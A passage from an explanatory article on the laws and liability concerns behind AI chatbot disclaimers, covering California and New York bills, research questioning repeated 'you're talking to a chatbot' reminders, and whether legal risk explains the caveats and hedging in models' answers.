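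None of these notices has to identify a doubtful claim. AB 3030 is the most useful of the four for checking medical information, because it requires contact details for a human. It exempts messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed, so the notice marks the AI-written messages from a clinic that nobody qualified had to check. If review catches errors, the marked messages will be wrong more often, and the notice will give patients some information about reliability. But the law covers health providers, so it doesn't apply when someone asks ChatGPT about a drug at home.

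As drafted, New York Senate bill S7263 would make a chatbot's owner liable if the chatbot gave substantive advice that would be a crime of unauthorised professional practice if a person gave it. Putting a disclaimer such as "I am an AI, not a doctor" before medical advice might not be enough to avoid liability, because the advice itself would be unchanged.

### The objection to repeated reminders

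In a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminding people they're talking to a chatbot may not protect those who use chatbots for companionship, and may harm some of them. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the argument.

Lawmakers assume that people will become less attached to a chatbot if they remember that it isn't human. But in several studies, people in relationships with chatbots formed strong attachments even though they knew this. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip about them. Confiding tends to increase closeness, so reminding them that it isn't human could make them more attached.

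The researchers also worry that reminders could distress isolated people, who may feel more alone when told that their only source of support isn't a person. They warn that in the most extreme cases, reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They call for research on when to send reminders and when to pause them.

This argument rests on related studies rather than a trial of the reminders that New York and California require, so the size of the risk is unknown. One counterargument is that even if reminders do nothing to reduce attachment, they can prevent deception when a child or a confused adult thinks a person is replying. That would justify a clear notice at the start more easily than repeated notices to someone who already knows. The objection is also weaker for a factual question about a drug, since the researchers expect reminders to do less harm in less emotional conversations.

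### How far liability explains the caveats

Liability is a more plausible motive for fixed notices and terms of use than for other disclaimers. OpenAI relied on them in court, and the judge gave them weight on two issues. A company can also prove them easily, with a screenshot and a record that the user accepted the terms. But OpenAI used such warnings before Walters sued, so the ruling can't have been the original reason for them. OpenAI may have adopted them partly out of fear of lawsuits and partly to inform users.

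The case for caveats that the model writes is weaker. Wording inside an answer can help a company, since Cason did count ChatGPT's statement that it couldn't open the link. But a company can't be sure that a model will include a role disclaimer every time, or that it won't contradict the disclaimer in its next reply, so a cautious lawyer would have good reason to prefer the fixed line below the text box.

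The audits also suggest that liability isn't the main cause of role disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues collected the models' answers before the May 2025 ruling, and OpenAI's newer models had already almost stopped producing such disclaimers. Companies still faced legal risk, so that risk alone can't explain the fall. They may have decided that fixed notices and referrals gave enough protection, but this is a guess.

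Liability plausibly helps explain why models refer users to professionals, given OpenAI's written rules on medical advice and its stated aim of avoiding legal harm. It explains little about why models hedge, or why an answer includes a statement of neutrality alongside a factual contradiction. Stronger evidence would have to come from inside the companies, such as instructions to raters or legal advice on the wording of answers.
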